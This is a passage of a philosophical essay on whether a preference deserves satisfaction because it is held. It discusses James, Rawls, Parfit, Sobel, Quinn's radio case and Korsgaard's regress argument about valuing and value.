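# Why Satisfy a Preference? Valuing, Value and the Preferences People Repudiate

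## What does it mean to say that a preference should be satisfied because it is held?

People commonly treat someone's wanting a thing as a reason to bring it about. Economists judge policies by how far people get what they prefer, and some engineers train AI systems on people's choices between rival answers. Philosophers disagree about whether the wanting itself is the reason, or whether the reason is something that accompanies it, such as the pleasure of getting the thing or some merit in the thing itself. The disagreement matters most when people reject their own wants, because they then want to do one thing but judge it better to do another.

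In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher William James gave a bold defence of the view that a preference should be satisfied because it is held. He invited his audience to pick any demand, however slight, from any creature, however weak, and to prove that nobody ought to meet it. The only proof he would accept was another creature with a contrary demand. He wrote that a desire "makes itself valid by the fact that it exists at all" and creates an obligation in proportion to its size.

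He reached this position by imagining a universe built up in stages. When it contains only physical facts, no state of it is better than another. Once it contains one sentient being, whatever that being feels to be good is good, since no outside standard exists by which the being could be wrong. When there are two, each can make claims on the other. James then asserted both that no obligation exists without an actual claim and that some obligation exists wherever there is a claim. The second assertion does not follow from the first, just as a rule that only members may vote does not give every member a vote. To support the second, he relied mostly on his challenge, which puts the burden of proof on whoever would leave a demand unmet. He also used "demand" and "desire" interchangeably, although a person can want something badly and ask nobody for it.

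James knew that not every demand can be satisfied. When demands conflict, his rule was to satisfy as many as possible and leave the least dissatisfaction. So on his view, a demand may go unsatisfied because other demands outweigh it, but never because it lacks merit.

The political philosopher John Rawls took nearly the opposite view. In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), he wrote that a compelling desire "does not argue for the propriety of its satisfaction", any more than a strong conviction is evidence of its own truth. He imagined two people with equal incomes, one content with milk, bread and beans, the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He argued that society owes the wine lover nothing extra, because people have some part in forming their tastes. Those with cheap tastes have presumably fitted them to the income they could expect, and it would be unfair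 to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight. James's principle implies that the wine lover's distress creates some obligation, which other demands may outweigh, whereas for Rawls it creates none, at least where justice is concerned.

Fehige and Wessels (1998) print the two passages together at the front of *Preferences*, a collection of essays. The disagreement is narrower than this pairing suggests. Rawls was discussing what citizens may claim from their shared institutions, and he could allow that the wine lover has a reason to spend his own money on wine. He also admitted that his argument assumes people can regulate and revise what they want. That assumption is a poor fit for a craving that someone has tried and failed to shake off.

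### Wants, preferences and reasons

A want, or desire, is an attitude towards a single thing, while a preference ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". People can easily want two things that exclude each other, such as a late night and a full night's sleep, but on the usual account nobody can, all things considered, prefer X to Y and Y to X at the same time. Many writers ignore the distinction, which does little harm unless a person is divided. Fehige and Wessels, for example, use "preference", "want", "wish" and "aim" interchangeably.

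Choices are an uncertain guide to either attitude. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists did not follow him. The philosopher Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, makes a related distinction between wanting a thing in the behavioural sense, which is merely being disposed to try to get it, and being genuinely attracted to it. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette that doesn't appeal to him wants it only in the behavioural sense.

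To value something is to care about it and treat it as worth caring about, which takes more than wanting it. Someone can want another handful of crisps without thinking crisps matter. But a mother who values her son's education would think something had gone wrong with her if she stopped caring about it.

People usually want things that have some merit or that they enjoy, which makes it hard to tell what the want contributes on its own. A bare want is a want considered apart from any merit in its object and any pleasure in getting it. Fehige and Wessels say that Popeye, who likes spinach, surely has a reason to get some, while Mary, who dislikes it and has no other use for it, has none. But Popeye's reason may come from the pleasure he takes in spinach. A cleaner test is Rawls's example, cited by Heathwood (2014) in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, of a gifted person whose aim in life is to count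 the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If he also takes no pleasure in counting, only the want is left.

In this literature, a preference is satisfied when the wanted thing comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied or even finds out. Heathwood retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, and they never meet again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit's want is satisfied, even though he never learns of it.

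A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, as distinct from whatever actually moves a person to act. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* (2011) describes an exasperated parent who hits a child for spilling her milk. The spill explains why the parent hit the child but does not justify it. Conversely, a man may have good reason to stop taking his arthritis medicine but keep taking it. Everyone agrees that wants move people to act, but there is dispute about whether wants also count in favour of doing anything.

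### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Later philosophers asked more generally whether people value things because they are good, or whether things are good because people value them. Vogt (2020) objects that this is not what Plato asked, since piety and being loved by the gods both plainly involve attitudes, and goodness may need a different account. Her objection concerns how to read Plato and doesn't undermine the general question, but it does suggest that one answer may not fit every kind of value.

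Subjectivists hold that a person's reasons, or what is good for them, ultimately depend on their own attitudes. Heathwood quotes an early modern precursor of the view, Spinoza's remark that we judge a thing good because we desire it. Strictly, that remark is about where our judgements come from, and someone could accept it and still think the judgements mistaken. The rival, object-based view is that reasons come from features of the thing wanted. On this view, the reason to save a child drowning in a shallow pond is that it would be good for her not to die. As Heathwood explains, a passer-by would have that reason even if he didn't care about the child and could not be brought to care.

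One way to choose between the two is to ask whether valuing can go wrong. McGinn, in *Whence Value?*, imagines a tribe that eats carrots and broccoli, which are equally nourishing and equally tasty. For no good reason, the tribe's religion declares carrots the godlier vegetable, and its members come to think carrots far more valuable. If they are mistaken, value does not follow from valuing. The case is suggestive but not decisive. The vegetables are equal partly because of their taste, and good taste plausibly depends on what the eaters like. A subjectivist can also try to argue that the tribe is mistaken by its own standards, because its members would drop the doctrine if they saw how little supported it.

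Anyone who wants to satisfy a preference because someone holds it assumes that holding it is reason enough, and that its object needs no merit of its own. Heathwood notes that this is awkward, since people thinking about their own interests seem to want things because those things would be good for them, rather than the things being good for them because they are wanted.

### Three separate claims

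To say that a preference deserves satisfaction because someone holds it may be to make any of these claims:

- A person's wanting a thing gives that person a reason to get it (the claim about reasons).
- Getting the thing is good for that person (the claim about welfare).
- A person's wanting a thing gives other people a reason to provide it (the claim on others).

James asserted that a preference makes a claim on other people, and Rawls denied a version of this. The economist John Harsanyi made a claim about welfare. In a passage Heathwood quotes, he wrote that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. "Good for" here means beneficial to someone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* distinguishes this from goodness as such by contrasting "It is good for him to talk to her" with "It is good that you came".

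Fehige and Wessels defend a set of views they call preferentialism, on which rational people do what they expect will best satisfy their own preferences and moral people do what will best satisfy everybody's. On this view, if Popeye wants spinach, he has a reason to get some, and other things being equal the rest of us ought to give him some. Preferentialism may be right, but its three claims need separate arguments, because each can be true when the other two are false.

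Suppose Parfit could pay anonymously for the stranger's treatment. A subjectivist about reasons will say that his sympathy gives him a reason to pay. Parfit found it implausible that a cure he never hears of would make his own life go better, though a few philosophers accept that it would. His sympathy does not give a passer-by a reason to help either. Any reason she has comes from the stranger's illness or her own sympathy. A thorough subjectivist about reasons has trouble with the general claim that one person's preferences give others reasons, since on that view the passer-by's reasons must rest on her own attitudes, not Parfit's.

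The claim about welfare can also be held on its own. Heathwood is attracted to the theory that our lives go well when we get what we want, but he is inclined to deny that wants are ever the original source of reasons. He reconciles the two views partly by considering when a want is held. In an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, a six-year-old boy decides that he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If he no longer wants the ride when he turns fifty, it does him no good. So a benefit depends on what people want when they get the thing. Since acts affect only the future, the want someone has while deciding is not what makes the outcome good.

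His other point is that the benefit lies in the combination of wanting a thing and having it, and part of something that gives reasons need not give reasons itself. If knowledge is good for us, we have reason to acquire it. Knowledge requires truth, but nobody concludes that we have reason to make just any proposition true. Even if satisfying a preference benefits someone, it also doesn't follow that others have reason to satisfy it. Winning may be good for a chess player who badly wants to win, but her opponent plausibly has no reason to let her. The argument from time is weakest in its premise that merely past wants never matter, which is very plausible for wants about roller coasters but less so for wants about burials.

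Burials also show how the claim on others might hold by itself. The living often follow the wishes of the dead about their remains. The dead can no longer act, so they have no reasons to get anything, and as Heathwood observes, it is not obvious that people honour such wishes for the dead person's benefit. Anyone who thinks these wishes still count accepts the claim on others without the other two.

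### Repudiated preferences

People repudiate preferences in at least three ways, and an invented person, Nora, illustrates two of them. Every night Nora opens a video feed on her phone and wishes she did not want to. She disowns the want while she still feels it. Her wish is a higher-order desire, a desire about her own desires. She prefers the feed to sleep if choices define preferences, but if preferences are evaluations, she may rank sleep higher and open the feed anyway.

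James cannot fully explain this case as an ordinary conflict of demands. Nora's want for sleep does compete with her want to open the feed, but she also wishes the want for the feed would go away. On any given night, that wish remains unfulfilled whether she opens the feed or not. If her disowning of the want affects whether it should be satisfied, we need a separate explanation of how.

Nora's other want belongs to a different stage of her life. At 25 she wanted a religious funeral, but at 60, having lost her faith, she rejects that wish. She isn't divided at either age, so the conflict is only between her younger and older selves. James allowed that a person's self on one day can make demands on their self on another, so he would at least recognise the younger Nora as a claimant. If a preference should be satisfied "because it is held", we now have to specify when it must be held. The obvious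 answer, the time of the event, doesn't help here because Nora will be dead at her funeral and will hold neither preference.

The remaining kind of repudiation is hypothetical. A person wants something and neither disowns the desire nor later rejects it, but would reject it on reflection. Heathwood describes a diner who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would probably not want it. Philosophers use the term "idealised preference" for what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and calm reflection. This kind of repudiation need not coincide with the others. Nora might learn everything about the feed and still be drawn to it, and at 25 she might have reflected long and carefully and still wanted the priest.

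The evidence also differs. Nora can tell a friend tonight what she thinks of the feed, and at 60 she can say what she thinks of the funeral. The diner's friend can mention the allergy and see whether the diner puts down his fork. But many philosophers who appeal to idealised preferences have in mind someone who knows and vividly appreciates all the relevant facts. Nobody is ever in that position, so what a person would want in it is always partly a guess.

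## Does wanting something give you a reason to get it?

The most modest claim for a preference is that it gives its holder a reason to act. If Nora wants to swim, she has some reason to go to the pool, even if nobody else has any reason to take her. In *Yes, the Theory Is Abstemious, But*, Reitsma (2017) gives the stock subjectivist example of a thirsty person, who has a reason to walk to the drinking fountain. But as with Popeye's spinach, the reason may come from something that accompanies the want, in this case the relief of drinking. Critics of subjectivism have looked for wants with no such accompaniment.

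### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thought they would keep asking, because they would assume he saw something desirable in the mud. Perhaps it was a symbol, or he found it delightful. If he insisted that he needn't see anything desirable in it, she thought he would be talking nonsense. She held that wanting requires "that a man should see what he wants under the aspect of some good" (quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*, 2009), though he may be wrong about the good he sees.

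Anscombe's claim about what makes a want intelligible may be too strong. People with the eating disorder pica crave earth or chalk, and some of them may be unable to say what is good about eating it, but nobody doubts that they want to. Her example is more troubling as a challenge to the idea that wanting something gives you a reason to get it. If the man told us what he found good about the mud, that would be his reason to get it, but if he found nothing good about it, it is hard to say what reason his wanting would give him.

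In 1993, the American philosopher Warren Quinn made this challenge by imagining himself in a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he acts intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. Many philosophers define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and by that definition he wants to turn on radios. Quinn denied that this gave him any reason to do so. The state might explain why he turned on a particular radio, but it did "not make the act sensible".

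Quinn offered no argument for this verdict. Smithies and Weiss supply one by asking what the man could reasonably conclude if he thought about what he was doing. He would notice that neither he nor anyone else gets anything out of it. He would know about his disposition only from watching himself act on it, and the mere fact that he keeps doing something doesn't count in its favour. They then appeal to the principle that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for that person, on reflection, to believe so. Without limits, this principle would rule out reasons that people are in no position to know about, such as the reason a diner with an undiscovered allergy has to refuse cherry pie. Smithies and Weiss therefore apply it only to what it is rational to do given the information one has.

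### Three features of a trip

Unlike Quinn's man, most people usually want things because of something they see in them. On one influential view, this is what wanting is. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that someone desires a thing when their attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. David Sobel criticises this account in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005). The legal philosopher Joseph Raz suggests that a desire with no rationale beyond itself is an alien impulse and has no authority.

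If Scanlon is right, to desire something is to be struck by apparent reasons for it. Good reasons favour the act without help from the desire, and being struck by bad reasons doesn't improve them. Tanyi's *An Essay on the Desire-Based Reasons Model* (2006) reduces the argument to two premises, that desires rest on reasons and that they transmit those reasons without adding to them.

Suppose Nora is thinking of spending a weekend at the seaside. An old friend lives there, the sea is warm enough for swimming, and the town has a museum she has long meant to visit. If these features have weights of 5, 3 and 2, they total 10. A colleague has asked for help moving house that weekend, and Nora's reasons to help weigh 11, so she should stay. But the more she thinks about the friend, the sea and the museum, the more she wants to go. If her want counts as a fourth reason, with a weight of 2, the trip's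 total rises to 12 and she should go. Yet neither the trip nor the colleague's need has changed. She wants to go because of the friend, the sea and the museum, so adding her want as a reason counts them twice.

A juror would make the same mistake if three pieces of evidence convinced her that the defendant was guilty and she then listed her own belief as a fourth. Parfit explains the error in *Rationality and Reasons*. The facts that make an aim worth achieving give us the same reason to have the aim as to pursue it. The desire is no part of that reason, and we would have the reason without it. Nora would still have her three reasons on a morning when she was too tired to feel like going anywhere.

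Parfit allows that a desire can bring further reasons with it, since getting what we want may give us pleasure and failing to get it may distress or distract us. If Nora would spend the weekend moping at home, the moping belongs on the list, rather than the desire itself. If she would forget about the seaside by lunchtime, the entry should come off, however much she wants to go now.

A subjectivist can accept all this but hold that the friend, the sea and the museum count in favour of the trip only because Nora cares about friendship, swimming and art. On this view, the weights of 5, 3 and 2 already measure how much she cares, and her want to go adds nothing because it derives from these concerns. Smithies and Weiss, who think that some desires do give reasons, agree about derived ones. If someone is drawn to turning on the radio only because he hates silence, the attraction adds nothing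 to the reason he already has from hating silence. So the double-counting problem is a reason not to add the want to the things that prompted it. It doesn't settle whether those things matter by themselves or because someone cares about them, and it doesn't apply to a want that isn't based on anything further.

### Where a chain of wants begins

Another of Parfit's arguments targets wanting something for its own sake. People often want one thing for the sake of another. In his example, someone wants medical treatment so that he can recover his health, wants his health so that he can finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it so that he will be famous after his death. If he wants fame for its own sake, he doesn't want it as a means to anything else.

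According to a desire-based theory, the man's reason to accept the treatment comes from his desire for fame. Parfit asks what reason he has to want fame. The merits of fame can't give him one, because on such theories there are no reasons of that kind. In a passage Sobel quotes, Parfit says that on these theories the reason "would have to be provided by our wanting this thing", and wanting something is no reason to want it. The man therefore has no reason for the desire on which the others depend. If a desire can give him a reason only when he has a reason for that desire, he has no reason to accept the treatment either. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit concluded that subjectivist theories are "built on sand".

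Subjectivists reply that justification has to stop somewhere. As Reitsma describes their position, a chain of justifications properly ends in a basic desire, such as thirst or a parent's concern for a child, and rationality doesn't demand a further reason for having it. Object-based chains end too. If someone takes a painkiller because agony is awful, few people would ask why it is awful. So the lack of a reason for the basic desire is not in itself a fault. Parfit must also claim that a justification can't properly end in an attitude held for no reason.

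His own view makes that hard to defend. He thinks we have no reason to like or dislike the sensations we do, so nobody has a reason to dislike the taste of liver. But he also thinks people who dislike it have a reason to avoid it. So he accepts that an attitude held for no reason can create a reason, at least when the attitude is liking or disliking. He can keep the argument about chains only if liking something is different in kind from wanting it.

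### The Agony Argument

Parfit called a different argument against subjectivism "decisive". David Sobel's *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* examines the argument as it appears in a draft of *On What Matters*. Parfit starts from the premise that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and argues that subjectivists can't account for this reason. He imagines someone who knows that a future event will put him in agony, has thought the matter through with ideal care and information, and still has no desire to avoid the agony. If reasons depend on present desires, this person has no reason to take an easy precaution, such as asking for an anaesthetic. That is very hard to believe, so Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false.

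Critics have long complained that subjectivists can't give callous people a reason to be moral. Many subjectivists agree that callous people may have no such reason, but hardly anyone would say that a person may have no reason to avoid their own agony.

Parfit considered two replies. The first is that the case is impossible, because a sensation isn't agony unless the person desperately wants it to stop. But the person will want this only once the agony has started, and can be indifferent beforehand. The second is that the person's future desire gives him a reason now to avoid the agony. Parfit answered that the theories he was attacking count only present desires, or the desires a person would have now after deliberating well.

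Sobel thinks subjectivists can take future desires into account. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, under which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. In this argument, Parfit doesn't dispute that subjectivists can explain why a man in agony has a reason to escape it. Under the principle, the man therefore has a reason to ask for the anaesthetic beforehand, while he still can.

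One might object that the man doesn't care about the principle, so a subjectivist has no right to impose it on him. Sobel answers that subjectivists never needed people to agree with subjectivism itself. They say that desires provide reasons even for someone who doesn't care whether they do. He also points out that the principle requires people to look after whatever they will come to want, without requiring them to want anything in particular. In this it resembles the consistency requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C, which philosophers have always regarded as compatible with subjectivism.

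Parfit had already answered a similar proposal by the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith considered someone who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this person's desires are less coherent than they could be because he draws an arbitrary line. Parfit replied that the line is arbitrary only because the day an ordeal falls on is no reason to mind it less, whereas its being less painful is. He said that only an object-based theory can appeal to such facts. Sobel objects that this assumes what Parfit has to prove. A subjectivist can say that the pain matters on Tuesday because the person will mind it on Tuesday. If someone insists that this is no longer subjectivism, Sobel is happy to give up the label, since all reasons would still come from concerns that nobody has a reason to have. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith also rejects Parfit's arguments against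 subjectivism.

I think most readers would agree that Sobel's reply succeeds in the case of agony, but his principle is too broad as it stands. A decent man may learn that he will become vicious and want to torture people. If he will then have a reason to torture, the principle gives him a reason to prepare now. Sobel calls such cases difficult and limits his discussion to people whose present values don't oppose their future ones.

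Even if the Agony Argument succeeded, it would show at most that some reasons don't depend on present wants, because it concerns a man who has a reason but lacks the want. It wouldn't settle whether a bare want gives someone a reason. Quinn's case raises that question, since his man has something like a want but apparently no reason to act on it.

### Desires in the background

People oppose subjectivism partly because it seems to misdescribe how we think. Someone deciding whether to visit a friend usually thinks about the friend, not about their own desires. A person who thought only "this would satisfy a desire of mine" would seem rather self-absorbed.

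The American philosopher Mark Schroeder addresses this question in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) with an example that Kirwin repeats in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (2023). Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it. There will be dancing at a party, which is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. On Schroeder's account, Ronnie's reason is the fact that there will be dancing. His desire to dance explains why that fact is a reason for him, but the desire isn't part of the reason, and he needn't think about it. Similarly, the rules of chess explain why the fact that a king is exposed is a reason to move it, but a player can make the right move by looking at the king, without thinking about the rules.

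Philip Pettit and Michael Smith had made a related point in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990), arguing that a desire can help to explain a decision from the background while the person deciding attends only to the merits of the options. They were concerned with what moves people, whereas Schroeder was concerned with what makes a fact count in favour of an act. Sobel's *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality* (2007) compares subjectivism with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their results. A consequentialist can say what makes acts right without advising people to calculate results before every act. In the same way, a subjectivist can say that claims about reasons are true because of people's desires without telling anyone to deliberate about desires.

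This is a good answer to the charge of self-absorption. It also solves the double-counting problem, since desires are no longer on the list of reasons. Nora's love of swimming explains why the warm sea is on the list.

It doesn't help with Quinn's man, however. If a desire to dance can turn the fact that there will be dancing into a reason, a desire to turn on radios should be able to turn the fact that a radio is off into one. Schroeder replies that we shouldn't trust our confidence that someone in such a case has no reason at all, because people rarely mention reasons of negligible weight. Smithies and Weiss say something similar about the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a man who has a yen to drink a can of paint. On their view, when we say that he has no reason to drink it, we mean that he has no reason strong enough to act on. That may be right about the paint, where the prospect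 of being sick explains why the yen doesn't prevail. But turning on a radio has almost no downside for Quinn's man. If he had even a feeble reason to do it, doing it would often be the sensible choice, and it doesn't seem to be.

### Attraction and compulsion

A more promising reply is that Quinn's man doesn't want to turn on radios at all. Heathwood's distinction between wanting something in the behavioural sense and being genuinely attracted to it fits the case well, because the man is disposed to turn radios on but feels no attraction to doing so.

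Smithies and Weiss build a theory on this difference. To feel attracted to something is to experience it in a positive light, as a hungry person experiences food. A feeling of compulsion presents something as inevitable without making it look good. Someone about to vomit, for example, may feel an irresistible urge without finding the prospect appealing. They conclude that the man's disposition isn't a desire and gives him no reason. If he felt attracted to having radios on for its own sake, he would have a desire and some reason to act on it.

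Ruth Chang had already argued for a similar conclusion against Parfit, Scanlon and Raz. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (2004), she accepts that many reasons come from the value of what people pursue, but argues that some come from desires that involve a felt attraction. When someone with such a desire says "because I feel like it", that can be a genuine justification. Her opponents suspect that the real reason is the pleasure of giving in or the discomfort of holding out. Chang thinks the feeling can count as a reason even when such considerations don't explain why it does. Sobel notes that even Scanlon allows that just feeling like doing something might be a reason, though only in "special, rather trivial cases".

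It is hard to explain why being attracted to something should give a person a reason to pursue it if there is nothing good about it. Smithies and Weiss say that feeling positively about doing something gives a person a reason to believe that it has some value, and that this is enough to give them a reason to do it. That is plausible when the feeling is the only evidence they have. But Smithies and Weiss also accept that people can feel attracted to things they know to be worthless. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it's straight, but that person has no good reason to believe it's bent. Likewise, if an attraction gives someone a reason to act because it is evidence of value, it should stop doing so when they know the evidence is misleading.

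Part of the disagreement is about the word "reason". Smithies and Weiss discuss what it is rational to do given one's information. Parfit uses "reason" for what the facts support. He says that if he falsely believes his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to. He could therefore agree that a felt attraction makes an act rational and still deny that it gives anyone a reason.

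Philosophers who think that value comes first disagree about harmless cases. Reitsma discusses Rachel Cohon's example of a basic desire to stick one's finger in goo. Cohon holds that the desire gives no reason to do so, because there is nothing good about having a finger in goo. Susan Wolf allows that it might give one, provided that the act isn't positively bad. Reitsma writes that if he had this impulse, he would be inclined to see it as a small protest against prim standards of cleanliness. That defence is appealing, but it answers Anscombe's question by treating the goo as a symbol, so the reason no longer comes from the desire alone.

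### Vanilla and chocolate

Subjectivism looks strongest in matters of taste. If one person prefers vanilla ice cream and another prefers chocolate, neither is mistaken. Each has more reason to eat their favourite, and the obvious explanation is that they prefer it. Sobel uses such cases against Scanlon and Parfit, who want to explain all or nearly all reasons without appealing to desires. He also doubts that Raz would call his preference for Diet Coke over Diet Pepsi an alien impulse.

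Scanlon's explanation is that the point of eating ice cream is to enjoy it, and people enjoy different flavours. Sobel replies that this depends on what enjoyment is. If it is a distinctive sensation, like pins and needles, somebody could have the sensation and dislike it, and it is hard to see what mistake they would be making or why they should seek it out. If enjoying an experience is instead wanting it, while having it, for the way it feels, that fits the examples much better, but then a desire is part of the explanation after all.

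Scanlon tried to find a position between these. He agreed that an experience is pleasant only if the person wants it while it is going on, but suggested that the wanting changes the experience and that the quality of the changed experience gives the reason. Sobel asks whether the person must also like the changed experience. If so, two people could have exactly the same changed experience and only the one who liked it would have a reason, so the experience alone can't be the source of the reason. If not, someone could have a reason to seek out a taste he dislikes, simply because of how it feels, and hardly anyone believes that about the taste of ice cream.

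Chang objected that a desire may accompany whatever gives the reason without giving it. Sobel accepts the general point but says that nobody has offered a convincing account of what else gives the reason. Parfit's view of pain suggests one. He says that what is bad when we are in pain is the whole state of having a sensation and disliking it. The corresponding good would be the whole state of having a taste and liking it. Heathwood points out that part of something that gives a reason need not give one itself, so Parfit can deny that the liking is the reason. Even so, if someone stops liking chocolate ice cream overnight, their reason to eat it has gone, although it tastes the same. Sobel is therefore right that, at least in matters of taste, reasons depend on people's attitudes and not just on the merits of flavours.

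Kirwin defends the opposite view even here. She suggests that different people are good at perceiving different kinds of value, much as a janitor in a professor's study notices the banana skin in the wastepaper basket while a botanist notices the rare orchids, though both things are really there. When Kirwin came to like Rothko's paintings, it seemed to her that she had discovered a depth they had always had. She aims to show that a difference in taste is compatible with value that exists independently of us, and she doesn't claim to prove that such value exists. The account is attractive for paintings, where people can learn to see more, but it is harder to believe that someone who prefers vanilla has failed to notice something about chocolate.

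Liking something is different from wanting it, so none of this shows that a want by itself gives you a reason to get what you want. In Parfit's sense of "like", people can like only what they are experiencing, but they can want things that are far off or never happen. They often want things they turn out not to like. Sobel mentions someone who strongly wants pineapple but is badly mistaken about how it tastes. Suppose he must choose between pineapple, which he will find disgusting, and melon, which he doesn't want but will love. His tastes give him reason to choose the melon.

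Sobel would not be troubled by this. He argues that likings may be a kind of desire, and that the differences Parfit lists show only that liking an experience differs from wanting to be in a state one likes. He adds that subjectivists have sensibly denied that all desires give reasons. On their view, a desire gives a reason only if it is based on accurate information about its object, and nobody has better information about a taste than the person tasting it. Whether such desires can be trusted more generally is a separate problem. If Sobel is right, taste supports a form of subjectivism that gives no weight to the uninformed want for pineapple. And since people enjoy the tastes they have reason to seek, the best evidence for subjectivism comes from cases that involve enjoyment as well as wanting.

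### What a bare want contributes

That leaves felt attractions from which the person expects no enjoyment. Suppose Nora can walk home past the park or past the station, and tonight she feels like going past the park. If the routes are otherwise equally good, it makes sense to follow the feeling. But it would make as much sense to toss a coin, so a tie can't show whether the feeling is a weak reason or no reason at all. If going past the park takes two minutes longer, she still wouldn't be foolish to go that way, which suggests that the feeling has some weight. But the most likely explanation is that she will enjoy the park. If she knows from experience that the feeling will vanish when she reaches the park and that she will be bored for the rest of the walk, the two extra minutes seem wasted. People's intuitions about such cases are faint, and Chang could reasonably insist that the feeling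 still has a little weight, but it can't have much.

Making the want stronger doesn't seem to create a reason either. Parfit notes that on most desire-based theories, stronger desires give stronger reasons. But if Quinn's man became twice as determined to turn on radios, he would have no more reason to do it than before, though he might have more reason to seek treatment for the urge.

Merely being disposed to pursue something gives you no reason to pursue it, and if you want something for its merits, wanting it adds no reason beyond those merits. Feeling attracted to something may give you a weak reason, enough to justify a small indulgence. If Rawls's grass-counter takes no pleasure in counting, he has at best this weak kind of reason to count, and he would have a stronger reason to do almost anything else with his afternoon. If he also thinks the counting is worth doing and has built his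 life around it, he has more than a bare want, and any stronger reason to count would have to come from that commitment.

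## Can valuing a thing make it valuable?

Even if the grass-counter values his counting, his neighbours may think he is wasting his life. Whether they could be right depends on whether valuing a thing can make it valuable. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, compares two people who say "Out!". An umpire who says it reports something that has already happened, and can be wrong, while a boss who says it to an employee makes it true by saying it. If valuing is like the umpire's call, the grass-counter may have misjudged what counting is worth, but if it is like the boss's, counting is worth doing because he values it.

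Realists hold that some things have value whether or not anybody values them, so they think valuing is like umpiring. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard disagrees, writing in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025) that all value came into existence with life. She complains that realists never really answer a person who asks why they must do something difficult. If the person keeps asking, realists eventually declare that some things simply have authority over us. Korsgaard also doubts that we could detect such values if they existed. As Kahn puts it in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, there are no Geiger counters for goodness. But nobody needs special insight to know that food is good for a hungry animal.

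Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that rational choice can make a thing good, a view she attributes to Kant. She doesn't think that wanting a thing is enough to make it good. In the later *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, she contrasts her view with both realism and theories on which any object of desire is good.

### Korsgaard's regress argument

Kant held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to decide on one's ends by rational choice. In 1986 Korsgaard published an account of his argument for this, which she has since revised several times. In outline, it runs:

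1. When we choose something rationally, we treat it as good.
2. Most of the things we choose are not good in themselves.
3. They must therefore be good because we choose them.
4. So we must treat our own capacity to choose as valuable.

In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) illustrates the argument with a slice of chocolate cake. Someone who rationally chooses to eat it must think that eating it is good in some way. The cake has no value of its own, and satisfying a desire isn't enough to explain this, since someone with bulimia might satisfy a desire by eating cake without thinking it good to do so. The natural answer is that the cake is good for the person eating it. But that can justify the choice only if she thinks she matters. If she thought her life was utterly worthless, she would find it hard to see why she should benefit it.

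Philosophers call this a regress argument because it works backwards from each good thing to the condition that makes it good. Kahn traces the steps for a piece of chocolate. Eating it is good because someone has an inclination to eat it. But satisfying an inclination is good only if it contributes to the person's happiness, so a gout sufferer's craving for red meat doesn't make the meat good. As Korsgaard reads Kant, happiness is in turn good only if the person deserves it, which requires a good will. She takes a good will to be the capacity for rational choice, exercised well, and the regress stops there.

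### What the critics reject

Kahn notes that some philosophers reject step 1 because they think people can pursue ends they don't regard as good. Nora seems to do this when she opens the video feed while thinking she ought to be asleep. Korsgaard can reply that her argument concerns choices people take to be rational, and Nora doesn't think her choice is rational.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is more vulnerable. Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity With Respect?*, argues that one can reject realism without concluding that choosing things makes them good. He appeals to quasi-realism, a view he associates with the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Quasi-realists think that calling a thing good expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing a property it has. But the attitude may favour the thing whether or not anybody chooses it. Ridge cites Allan Gibbard's discussion of a woman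 with anorexia who prefers starvation to a figure plump enough to keep her alive. Gibbard accepts norms that forbid starving for a trim figure, whatever a person prefers, and he can do so without believing in mysterious properties.

The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni makes a related objection, which Erkan (2025) discusses in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*. Even if valuing something means endorsing it on reflection, it doesn't follow that our endorsement makes it good. A doctor who recommends penicillin endorses it, but penicillin is good because it kills bacteria. One of Korsgaard's own examples seems to support her critics. In a passage Ridge quotes, she says that a mountaineer can explain her climbing by describing the wide views and the struggle with the elements, whereas someone who says "I just want to" gives no reason. Ridge observes that the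 natural reading is that the mountaineer chooses to climb because climbing is good, not the other way round.

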